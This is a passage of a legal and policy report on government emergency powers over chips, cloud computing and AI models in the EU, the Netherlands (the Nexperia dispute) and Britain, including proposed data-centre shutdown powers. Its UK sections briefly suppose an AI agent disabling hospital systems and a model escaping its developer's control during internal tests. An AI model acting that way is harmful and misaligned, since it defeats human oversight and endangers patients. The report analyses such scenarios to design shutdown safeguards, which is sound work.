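A national authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption must alert the Commission. The Commission then calls an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, which represents all the member states, and consults foreign governments that might help. The Board can discuss whether member states should buy chips together, but at this stage nobody can compel a company to act.

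The compulsory powers become available only in a "crisis stage". This requires serious disruptions that cause significant shortages, and the shortages must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors to an extent that seriously harms how those sectors function. The Act lists 13 critical sectors, including energy, health, defense and digital infrastructure.

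If the Commission has concrete and reliable evidence that both conditions are met, it can propose a crisis stage to the Council. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population. A crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can prolong it. All compulsory measures end when the crisis stage ends.

The second condition rules out many shortages that would hurt AI companies. A year's wait for new chips would disrupt an AI developer's plans but might not affect hospitals or power grids. The Council would need evidence that the shortage was disabling a critical sector.

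The Council does not appear to have activated the crisis stage as of early December 2026. It did not do so in late 2025, when a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia interrupted supplies to European carmakers. Nobody therefore knows how quickly ministers would agree or how well the compulsory powers would work.

### What the Commission can compel in a chip crisis

Once the Council has activated the crisis stage, the Commission can use three tools: information requests, priority-rated orders and common purchasing.

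The Commission can require companies in the chip supply chain to report what they can make, how much, and what is disrupting production. It may ask only for what it needs to assess the crisis or choose a response, and it cannot demand information whose disclosure would harm a member state's national security. A company that gives false information or misses the deadline, deliberately or through gross negligence, faces a fine of up to €300,000. Large chipmakers could easily afford this, so the requests depend heavily on their willingness to cooperate.

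The Commission's strongest tool is the priority-rated order, which works much like its US counterpart and overrides a plant's existing contracts. The Commission can give such an order to three groups:

- **Plants with a special EU status.** These are "integrated production facilities", which are built around a company's own production, and "open EU foundries", which offer much of their capacity to other companies. Both must be the first of their kind in the EU.
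- **Companies that accepted the duty in return for public support.** A member state can make it a condition of a subsidy.
- **Companies under a foreign priority order.** If another country makes an EU chipmaker serve that country's customers first, the company must tell the Commission. The Commission can respond with its own order if critical sectors in the EU would suffer significantly.

Most plants in the first two groups have accepted the risk of an order in exchange for benefits such as subsidies, faster permits or access to publicly funded pilot lines. The Commission normally cannot issue orders to an older plant that has never sought special status or support. The US Defense Production Act covers far more suppliers and can be used without a declared emergency.

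The orders can benefit only chip users in critical sectors, or companies that supply those sectors. Either must also have taken suitable precautions and still been unable to avoid or reduce the effects of the shortage. A hospital supplier that kept no stock and relied on one factory might therefore not qualify, even though patients would be harmed.

The plant receives a "fair and reasonable" price. The Act's preamble suggests basing it on average market prices over recent years and justifying any increase, for example by inflation or higher energy costs. If a plant makes 10,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) a month and the Commission orders 20% of its output, the order takes two million chips a month, at 1,000 simple control chips per wafer. If the plant is paid the average price of €2 per chip while the market price during the crisis is €10, it gives up €16 million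 a month.

Before issuing an order, the Commission must hear the company on whether the order is feasible. It cannot issue the order if the plant lacks the capability or capacity to fill it, even when giving it priority. Nor can the order impose an unreasonable economic burden that causes particular hardship, including a substantial risk to the company's survival. Losing the €16 million windfall would probably not meet that test, because the plant would still receive its usual price. A plant that had to shut down for weeks to change its equipment would have a better argument.

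The company isn't liable to customers whose deliveries it delays, as long as the delay was necessary to comply. Customers therefore bear much of the cost, as under the US law.

A plant that refuses faces a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day of delay, or 0.5% if it is a small or medium-sized company. A chipmaker with €10 billion in annual sales would pay up to about €410,000 a day, or about €100 million if it held out for a year. That is about 1% of its sales, a significant but bearable cost. The Act contains no prison sentence for managers.

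The third tool is common purchasing. If two or more member states request it, the Commission can buy chips for every state that wants to take part. It can also finance production in return for a priority right to the output. Common purchasing would stop European governments from bidding against each other, as several did for masks in 2020, but it does not compel anyone to sell and helps only if some supplier has chips available.

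### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

For most other goods, the EU relies on the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2747, which has applied since May 29, 2026. Legislators wrote it mainly to stop member states from closing borders and hoarding supplies in a crisis, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Under the Act, the Council can activate two special modes on a proposal from the Commission. It can activate vigilance mode when it finds a threat that could become an emergency within six months, and authorities then monitor supply chains for the goods and services the Council lists. It can activate emergency mode when a crisis is already severely disrupting free movement or supply chains in the EU, even if it has not activated vigilance mode first. Each mode lasts up to six months, and the Council can extend it for up to six months at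 a time.

In emergency mode, member states may not ban exports of crisis-relevant goods or services to one another. The Commission first asks companies to provide information voluntarily. If that is not enough, it can adopt a formal decision requiring a company to answer or explain why it cannot. A company may also refuse if answering could significantly disrupt its operations.

The Act's priority-rated requests are much weaker than the orders in the Chips Act. The Commission may ask a company to prioritise certain goods if there is a severe and persistent shortage and other measures have no prospect of working. It must state in the request that the company is free to refuse. The request becomes binding only if the company expressly accepts it, and the maximum fine for then failing to comply is €100,000.

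The price must take into account what the company gives up by filling the request, which is more generous than an average of past prices. A company that accepts is also protected from claims under its other contracts. Some manufacturers might therefore want a request, since it would let them serve a hospital first without paying damages to another customer.

The Act excludes semiconductors, which the Chips Act covers, as well as energy, medicines, financial services and defense products. The definition of a semiconductor covers materials and components, so the Commission could argue that a finished server falls outside the exclusion. A server maker that accepted a request would still need chips.

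For AI, the more important gap is that priority-rated requests cover goods but not services. The Council can list cloud computing as a crisis-relevant service, and the Commission can then ask cloud companies about shortages and recommend that member states share capacity. But the Commission cannot use this Act to put a hospital's computing jobs ahead of a chatbot's, even if the cloud company has agreed to be bound.

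### Large platforms in a crisis

The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, regulates online services, including social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Article 36 lets the Commission require the largest of them to act in a crisis, which the Act defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Wars, terrorist attacks, pandemics and earthquakes could qualify.

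The mechanism covers platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers an AI chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot or the service that includes it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, so size would not prevent the largest chatbots from being designated.

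The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. It can then require a company to assess whether its service is contributing significantly to the threat, to take proportionate measures against any such contribution, and to report on the results. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

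Under Article 36, the company chooses the measures. If AI-generated videos of a false evacuation order spread on a social network during a war, the Commission could require the network to address its part in spreading them. The network might label the videos, change its recommendation algorithm or promote official information. If its response failed, the Commission could make it review its choice, but could not use Article 36 to order it to delete a particular video or shut down. The Commission also could not use the article against the developer of the video model, unless that developer ran a designated service.

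Legislators added this mechanism in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Civil liberties groups objected that an early version would have let the Commission declare a crisis by itself and control online speech. The Board's role and the time limit partly address this objection, but the Commission still decides how to act on the Board's recommendation. A company that violates the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, a much stronger threat than the fines in the two supply laws. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36.

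### Taking a model off the European market

Europe's closest equivalent to the US order that took two Anthropic models offline is Article 93 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies often build into their products. The Commission can ask a developer to do three things:

1. Comply with its duties under the Act, such as documenting the model.
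2. Reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a "systemic risk" in the EU. This means a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely, for example through large-scale cyberattacks.
3. Restrict access to the model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it.

Although the article uses the word "request", a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

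The Commission would normally reach this point gradually. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, which may require access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a danger. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss the problem with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. In June 2026 the US government obtained similar promises from Anthropic, but only after the models had gone offline.

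The Commission can use Article 93 without an emergency declaration or the Council's approval. It is less clear how much evidence it needs to have a model withdrawn. The article requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but for withdrawal it requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that it may act without an evaluation when the danger is urgent. A developer would answer that EU law requires proportionate measures, so the Commission should first show that a milder step would fail. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases.

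Withdrawing a model from the EU would be easier to carry out than the US ban on foreigners. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer could block connections from the EU without checking anyone's citizenship. Some users would get around the block with software that hides their location, and European companies that had built products on the model would have to find another. The developer could keep serving customers elsewhere.

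Withdrawing a model would do much less if its weights were already public, since people would keep the copies they had downloaded. The Act defines "recall" for AI systems (the products built on models) but not for models themselves, so it is unclear how much a developer would have to do about copies it doesn't control.

The Act does not cover AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It also gives the Commission no right to use a model it has withdrawn from the market. The Commission can therefore use Article 93 to protect Europeans from a dangerous model, but not to keep a useful one available if a foreign developer or government cuts off Europe's access.

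The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, a year after developers' duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. No request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model appears to have become public by early December 2026, so courts have not yet reviewed these powers.

### The proposed Chips Act 2.0 and the cloud and AI law

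On June 3, 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the Chips Act in the same package as the Cloud and AI Development Act. Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) describes the package as an effort to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Both acts are still proposals. The Parliament's industry committee has the chips proposal, according to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). The first Chips Act took about 19 months from proposal to law. At the same pace, its replacement would take effect in early 2028.

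The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would leave the rules for activating the crisis stage unchanged. One passage in its introduction says the Commission would activate the stage, but the binding text in Article 39 still gives that decision to the Council. Priority-rated orders would work much as they do now. The duty to accept them would apply to a redefined group of supported projects, and a project that lost its EU recognition would keep the duty for the period originally set.

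The larger changes would come before a crisis. Today the Commission can compel answers only after the Council has voted. Under the new Article 38, it could send formal information requests as soon as it saw a risk of serious disruption, after consulting the Board. The requests could go to any company offering chip-related products or services in the EU, which could include one based in Taiwan. Companies could avoid individual requests by joining a new platform for sharing supply data, open only to European companies. The Commission's evaluation of the current Act found that the EU knows too little about chip supply chains to prepare well.

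Article 32 would go further by letting the Commission designate a critical industry as "risk-prone" and recommend precautions. If the industry did not adopt enough of them, the Commission could require companies to assess their risks, buy from a second supplier or hold stocks of particular chips. It would not need to show that a crisis had begun, and the Council would not vote on the designation. These would be some of the EU's most intrusive powers over companies that buy chips rather than make them.

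That shift toward stockpiling makes sense, because a government can't force a factory to produce chips it doesn't know how to make, but it can require a power company to keep six months of spare parts. The main drawback is that stockpiling raises demand, so requiring every power company, bank and hospital to build up stocks at the same time could cause some of the shortages the rule was meant to prevent.

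The Commission also wants an open foundry for advanced chips in the EU. Under its proposal, pilot production would take place between 2030 and 2033, but new money for such projects would depend on the EU's next long-term budget (2028 to 2034). The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version of the assessment in January 2026. In March it approved a revised version but still found too little analysis of the risk of wasting money. Technology Industries of Finland, a trade association, thinks the proposed framework is right but its success will depend on where the money goes and who decides, according to Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026).

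The cloud and AI law is meant to encourage new data centers across the EU, which the Commission expects to create demand for advanced AI chips, including any that Europe eventually produces. The chips proposal mentions no power in that law to take over data centers or ration computing in an emergency. Still, more data centers in the EU would put more computing hardware under member states' own laws.

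### A sudden loss of Taiwanese AI chips

Suppose a blockade stops all chip exports from Taiwan. Nvidia and other AI chip designers lose their main manufacturer, and European cloud companies receive no new machines. The chips already in European data centers keep working, so the first effects are canceled expansions, higher prices and difficulty replacing failed hardware.

National authorities would alert the Commission, and the Board would meet. The Commission would then have to show that the shortage was harming critical sectors. Its case would be easier to make because data center and cloud companies count as digital infrastructure, one of those sectors. A hospital losing its cloud service would be strong evidence, but an AI developer being unable to start a larger training run would not. A blockade would also cut off many ordinary chips for cars, medical equipment and telephone networks,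 which would probably give the Council a clearer reason to act.

Once the crisis stage began, the Commission could order only what European plants were able to make.

| What Europe needs | Could the Commission order it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | No | No EU plant makes them, and a plant must be capable of filling the order |
| Processors for ordinary servers | Perhaps some | Intel makes advanced processors in Ireland, but the Commission could order them only if the plant fell into one of the three groups |
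| Power chips, sensors and simple control chips | Yes | European companies make these in large numbers, though only some of their plants have accepted the duty |
| Machines for making chips | Probably not | The Act covers chips, intermediate products and materials, and does not list equipment |
| Time on AI chips already in Europe | No | The orders cover products, not computing services |

The Commission's proposal acknowledges that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, those below 5 nanometers. ESMC, a factory that Taiwan's TSMC and three European partners are building in Dresden, is designed to make older kinds of chips and is not due to start production until 2027. Its planned wafer capacity would be large enough. A standard wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI chips, so 100,000 chips would take about 1,700 wafers before allowing for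 defects, little more than a day's work for a factory designed to process 40,000 wafers a month.

An order could not close that gap. Redesigning an Nvidia chip for an older production line could take a year or more, and the resulting chip would be slower and use more power. Advanced AI chips also need special memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, and a difficult final assembly step that TSMC does mainly in Taiwan. Every maker of leading chips depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, but even if ASML gave Europe its whole output, a new factory would take years to build.

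Priority orders would be useful for the simpler chips. A data center needs power chips and network equipment as well as AI processors, and a hospital scanner may stop working for lack of a cheap control chip. The Commission could direct European output to these uses at ordinary prices. Other customers would get less, because an order doesn't increase a plant's output.

Common purchasing might get Europe some AI chips from stocks abroad or from TSMC's factories in Arizona. But the US government could give its own programs priority for the Arizona chips or restrict their export. A joint European bid would keep France and Germany from outbidding each other, but it would not prevent either US action.

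The EU could also try to keep the chips it already has. A separate 2015 regulation lets the Commission restrict exports during a shortage of essential products, as the Commission did for protective equipment in 2020 and Covid-19 vaccines in 2021. An export restriction could stop a trader from shipping AI chips to a higher bidder in Asia, but it would not stop a cloud company in Frankfurt from renting the same chips to a customer in Asia, because the chips would stay in Germany.

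To get computing time, the Commission would therefore have to rely on persuasion or on the national laws of the countries that host the data centers. If the proposed stockpiling rules had been in force for several years, critical industries might also have spare parts for repairs. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and few hospitals or power companies could justify storing thousands of them.

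## The Dutch order against Nexperia and British emergency powers

The EU did not use its chip crisis powers in the autumn of 2025, when European carmakers began to run short of simple parts. The shortage came after the Dutch government took a veto over the decisions of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, without buying a share in it. Britain had already forced Nexperia to sell a factory. British ministers also have emergency powers that could reach data centers and networks, though they do not appear to have used them on an AI company.

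Nexperia makes transistors, diodes, power chips and basic logic chips, not AI processors. Many of these parts sell for a few cents. In cars they control headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes, according to the Associated Press report *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (ClickOrlando, 2026). The company is based in Nijmegen, and the Chinese electronics firm Wingtech has indirectly owned it since 2019.

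### The minister's order

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952. The Act lets ministers give orders to the owners of goods so that the goods remain available in an emergency. No minister had used it before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The government announced the order on October 12, and Karremans set out his reasons in a memorandum two days later.

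The order barred Nexperia for one year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a Dutch and European business, or Europe's supply of its chips. He could therefore stop the company from moving its patents to Shanghai, but the order did not dictate what its factories made or whom they supplied.

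Karremans acted before any shortage existed. He cited serious governance failures, including what he called improper transfers out of the company, and the risk that Europe would lose the knowledge and capacity to make these chips. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) notes that legislators meant the Act for national emergencies and threats. Using it against suspected mismanagement stretched that purpose, although the Act gives ministers wide discretion to decide when an order is necessary.

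The government said it was not targeting any other country, but the timing raised doubts. Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025) points out that the order came a day after the Trump administration extended US trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Wingtech was on that blacklist. A Dutch court ruling published that October quoted notes of a June meeting at which US officials said Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to win an exemption. The notes are good evidence of American pressure, but they do not prove that it caused the order. Nexperia's European managers took separate complaints about the chief executive to court.

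### The court's measures against the chief executive

On October 1, the managers asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, to intervene. The same day, the judges suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder. On October 7, after a hearing, they confirmed the suspension, appointed a temporary director and placed almost all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech kept its financial interest in the company but lost its votes.

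The main complaint was a conflict of interest. According to the October ruling, Nexperia had to order up to $200 million of wafers in 2025 from a Shanghai factory that Zhang controlled, although it needed no more than about $80 million worth. At a hearing on January 14, 2026, lawyers for Zhang and Wingtech described him as a successful businessman leading the company through geopolitical trouble, and said the government's move had taken Wingtech by surprise.

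On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation at Nexperia (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The judges found valid reasons to doubt that the company had been properly managed and left the October measures in place. According to Nexperia (2026), the doubts also covered some of Wingtech's actions since October. The court needs such doubts to order an investigation, but they do not amount to a finding that Zhang mismanaged the company.

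| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The minister | Nexperia's European managers |
| Purpose | To keep chips and know-how available in an emergency | To protect the company from mismanagement |
| Effect | A veto over changes to assets, patents, business and staff | Zhang suspended, a temporary director in place, and Wingtech's votes with an administrator |
| Duration | One year, but suspended after seven weeks | Still in force in November 2026 |

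The ordinary company court has therefore constrained Wingtech for much longer than the emergency law did, but it could act only because insiders asked it to. If a chip firm's managers and owners had agreed with each other, a government that wanted to direct the firm would have had only the Act.

### China's export ban and the car industry

On October 4, 2025, before the Dutch government had announced its order, China's Commerce Ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe, mainly in Hamburg and near Manchester, but sent about 70% of the resulting chips to China to be cut, packaged and tested. The Dutch minister could give orders to the head office in Nijmegen but could not make the packaging plant in Dongguan ship anything.

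Carmakers felt the effect within weeks. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to halt production. The chips were cheap but hard to replace, because carmakers must test a new part before using it in a brake or an airbag. If a car contains 500 Nexperia chips at an average of three cents each, a lack of €15 worth of parts can hold up a €30,000 vehicle.

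The company also began to split. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff that they could disregard instructions from abroad, and in late October the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the unit had not paid for them. This left Nexperia short of packaging capacity in Europe and without its usual wafer supply in China.

China began exempting some civilian shipments in early November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On November 19, Karremans suspended his order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called this a constructive step in response to Chinese measures to restore supply. He could still revive the order before its one-year term ran out at the end of September 2026. The suspension did not restore Wingtech's voting rights, which the court controlled.

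### A company divided between two legal systems

In 2026 the dispute moved into Dutch and Chinese courts. In May, Wingtech and its subsidiary Yuching Holding announced a claim in Guangdong that they provisionally valued at about €1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026). Nexperia replied on May 22 that it understood the Chinese court had not opened the case for trial.

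On November 3, Nexperia said it had begun its own case in Amsterdam, seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies. Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia accuses them of building a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the allegations and the calculation of the damages. Around the same time, a Dutch court granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The injunction gives Nexperia much less help against a factory that copies its designs for Chinese customers.

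The Enterprise Chamber went further on November 11, barring Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily management and ordering it to withdraw certain claims in China, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reports. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect inside China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). By November 16, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value since the start of the year.

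The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia plan to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to split up the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). A sale would end Wingtech's control more permanently than anything Karremans ordered.

The Dutch state directed a chip company without paying for it, and carmakers, their suppliers and Nexperia itself bore the costs. Control over the head office gave the state leverage over patents, contracts and management, but China controlled the factory, and its leverage over the finished goods took effect faster. A government that took charge of an AI chip designer would face the same problem if the chips were made abroad.

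The Netherlands would be in a stronger position with ASML, which assembles its chipmaking machines there, but ASML still depends on optics from Germany and light sources from California. The 1952 Act also concerns goods, so it would suit those machines well but probably could not cover a cloud service or model weights.

### British orders on acquisitions

In November 2022, Britain's business secretary ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales. Nexperia had raised its stake from 14% to full ownership the year before. The government was concerned about losing know-how in advanced chip materials and about Nexperia's access to nearby chip companies. Nexperia sold the factory to Vishay, an American company, for $177 million.

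The order relied on the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. Ministers can review a deal that gives someone control of a company, for example by raising their stake above 25%, 50% or 75% of its shares or votes. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure, the buyer must obtain approval first, and a deal completed without it is void. If ministers find a security risk, they can block or reverse the deal, or impose conditions that they reasonably consider necessary and proportionate. A condition might require that research stay in Britain or that a supervisor be placed inside the company.

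The Act also covers the acquisition of assets, including valuable information and techniques. In July 2022, in its first order blocking a deal, the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It could likewise stop a developer from selling its model weights to a foreign buyer, or from licensing them on terms that gave the buyer control over their use.

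The Act applies only to acquisitions, however, so ministers could not use it to make a British-owned lab delay a model or supply computing time to the army. It also does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI lab DeepMind, because it excludes deals completed before November 12, 2020.

### Requisition under the Civil Contingencies Act

The broadest British power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations. These can do almost anything that an act of Parliament could, and the Act expressly includes the requisition or confiscation of property "with or without compensation". Officials could take over a data center and its chips. They could also require a developer to hand over model weights, even if a file doesn't count as property, because regulations can also impose other duties. The Act's wording is much broader than that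 of the US Defense Production Act.

Britain's emergency powers apply only to events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in some part of the United Kingdom, or to war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy, communications or health services. The need must also be urgent, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to meet it. A cyberattack that disabled hospitals could qualify, but a wish to train a better national AI model than a rival country's would not.

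Suppose an AI agent disables the computers of several hospital groups, and the government needs 20,000 GPUs near London to run the replacement systems. The king would normally make the emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister could make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The government would have to put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they would lapse seven days later unless both houses approved them. Even with approval, they would expire after 30 days, by which time the GPUs would have supplied 14.4 million GPU-hours. Ministers could then make new regulations, which would have to meet the same tests and go back to Parliament.

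Each measure in the regulations must also be proportionate to the emergency, and the regulations cannot change the Human Rights Act, force anyone into military service or ban strikes. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months. Courts can strike them down for violating human rights, including the right to property, so the government would struggle to defend a requisition without payment, even though the wording of the Civil Contingencies Act allows it.

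No government appears to have used Part 2 since Parliament passed it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new statute instead. That record suggests ministers would prefer to ask Parliament for specific powers in an AI emergency if they had a few days to do so.

### Suspending networks

Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a network provider's right to run some or all of its networks or services. The minister must reasonably believe this is necessary for national security, or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. Ofcom hears the provider's objections afterwards, and the suspension continues until Ofcom lifts it.

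A minister could use section 132 to cut the network connections to a data center where a dangerous agent was running. The equivalent American power requires a war or threat of war, but section 132 does not. Ofcom would have to act against every company that serves the building, and a training run could continue inside, as it could under the American power. Section 132 covers networks, communications services and facilities that support them. It is uncertain whether those facilities include a data center's own servers, and a chatbot fits the definitions poorly.

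The section might also allow an order restricting how British internet providers carry traffic to a foreign model, though that would be a clumsy substitute for shutting the model down.

### Proposals for last-resort powers

Some members of Parliament want a power written specifically for AI. By early June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates British rules on protecting essential services from cyberattack. The clause would let ministers order the shutdown of a data center or of AI systems running in one. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) had the support of 11 other MPs, including Labour members, two Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

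An order would require reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. The security or operation of an important network or information system has been compromised.
2. An AI system that a data center makes available has caused or contributed to this.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

Sobel's clause addresses a weakness of the American shutdown bill, which relies on the developer to stop its model. It would require data center operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. After a shutdown order, they could not restart until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Officials could therefore stop an agent whose developer had lost control of it, provided they knew which data center it was running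 in.

The clause also has gaps. Its definition covers only systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so an unreleased model that escaped during a company's internal tests might not count. The duty to install equipment does, however, extend to data centers used for training. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order, but the order would have no fixed end date. The clause expressly lets operators go to the High Court when officials enforce its requirements, for example by closing premises. To challenge a minister's initial shutdown order, they would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

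The clause was not added to the bill. MPs debated it with many others on June 16, but it was not among the three amendments they voted on, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons then passed the bill without a vote and sent it to the House of Lords.

In the same debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, raised a different danger. She pointed to the US order that had cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 four days earlier, and cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the British public cloud market (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). A shutdown power would not help a hospital that lost access to a model because of a US government decision.

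In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety net". *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) also covers the argument that British firms need to depend less on foreign technology. The Lords scheduled the bill for Grand Committee, where a single objection can defeat an amendment, so such a proposal had little chance there without government support.

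On August 24 the British government introduced amendments that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors, including data centers, to stop buying from a supplier or to disable and remove equipment they already have. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers would not have to name the supplier in public or send it a copy of the order. The supplier might therefore find the order hard to challenge. The amendments cover services as well as equipment, so a minister could probably use them to make a hospital or an energy company stop using a particular AI model.

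By early September, ministers were also looking into a power to limit access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On October 12, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government introduced an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and later regulations will supply the detail.

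Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the October amendment would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Smith's complaint about the discretion this gives ministers is reasonable if they are to fill in the detail later. The worldwide reach matters less in practice, because Britain would struggle to inspect a company with no staff, servers or customers in the country. A power to inspect also falls well short of a power to switch a model off, which does not appear to have become British law by early December 2026.

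## Whether legal power over AI gives a state control of it

The Dutch minister could veto Nexperia's decisions in Nijmegen but could not force its plant in China to ship chips. Some writers think such limits on legal power matter little in the end, because every chokepoint has an owner the state can coerce, and so the state controls any layer of the AI stack it cares about enough. Their opponents answer that states depend on a few firms for the technology they want to control, that coercion weakens outside a state's territory, and that officials who can stop an AI system may be unable to run one.

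### The state as final controller

Ben Thompson makes a blunt case for the state in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in March 2026 just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. He argues that a rule matters only if somebody can enforce it, which is why he calls international law fake. He also takes literally Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, he argues, a company that decides how the military may use its models is building a power base that could rival the military, and no government would tolerate that. Thompson thinks Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

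Thompson concedes that current models are not yet that powerful, so his argument is partly a forecast. He also endorses an argument by Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, that does not depend on a forecast. Luckey argues that elected officials should decide how the military fights, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This is a good reason for companies to obey the law, but a weaker reason for them to give the Pentagon whatever it asks for, because voters also elect Congress, whose statutes limit the Pentagon.

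Coercion can also work when it is unlawful. In *Questioning Power*, a personal newsletter post, sergey argues that a company the government paralyzes for three years will drop out of the AI race even if it wins in court. In Anthropic's case, though, a judge blocked Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings 27 days after he announced it, and the company released two new models that June.

A state can also gain influence over AI companies without taking them over. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government could control AI labs, describes an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that officials will gain influence gradually, through many separate policy levers, instead of merging the labs into one government project.

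Thompson's argument is weak mainly because it treats the state as a single actor. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic while the Pentagon's National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model, and two federal courts reached opposite results on the exclusions. A company can survive one hostile part of a government by winning over another, though this is harder for a Chinese company. Destroying Anthropic would also have shown that the state was stronger, but it would not have given the military a better model.

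### What coercion does not obtain

The people who build the best models hold much of the knowledge about how those models work and where they fail. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* concludes that this makes the leading labs both indispensable partners for states and powerful geopolitical actors themselves.

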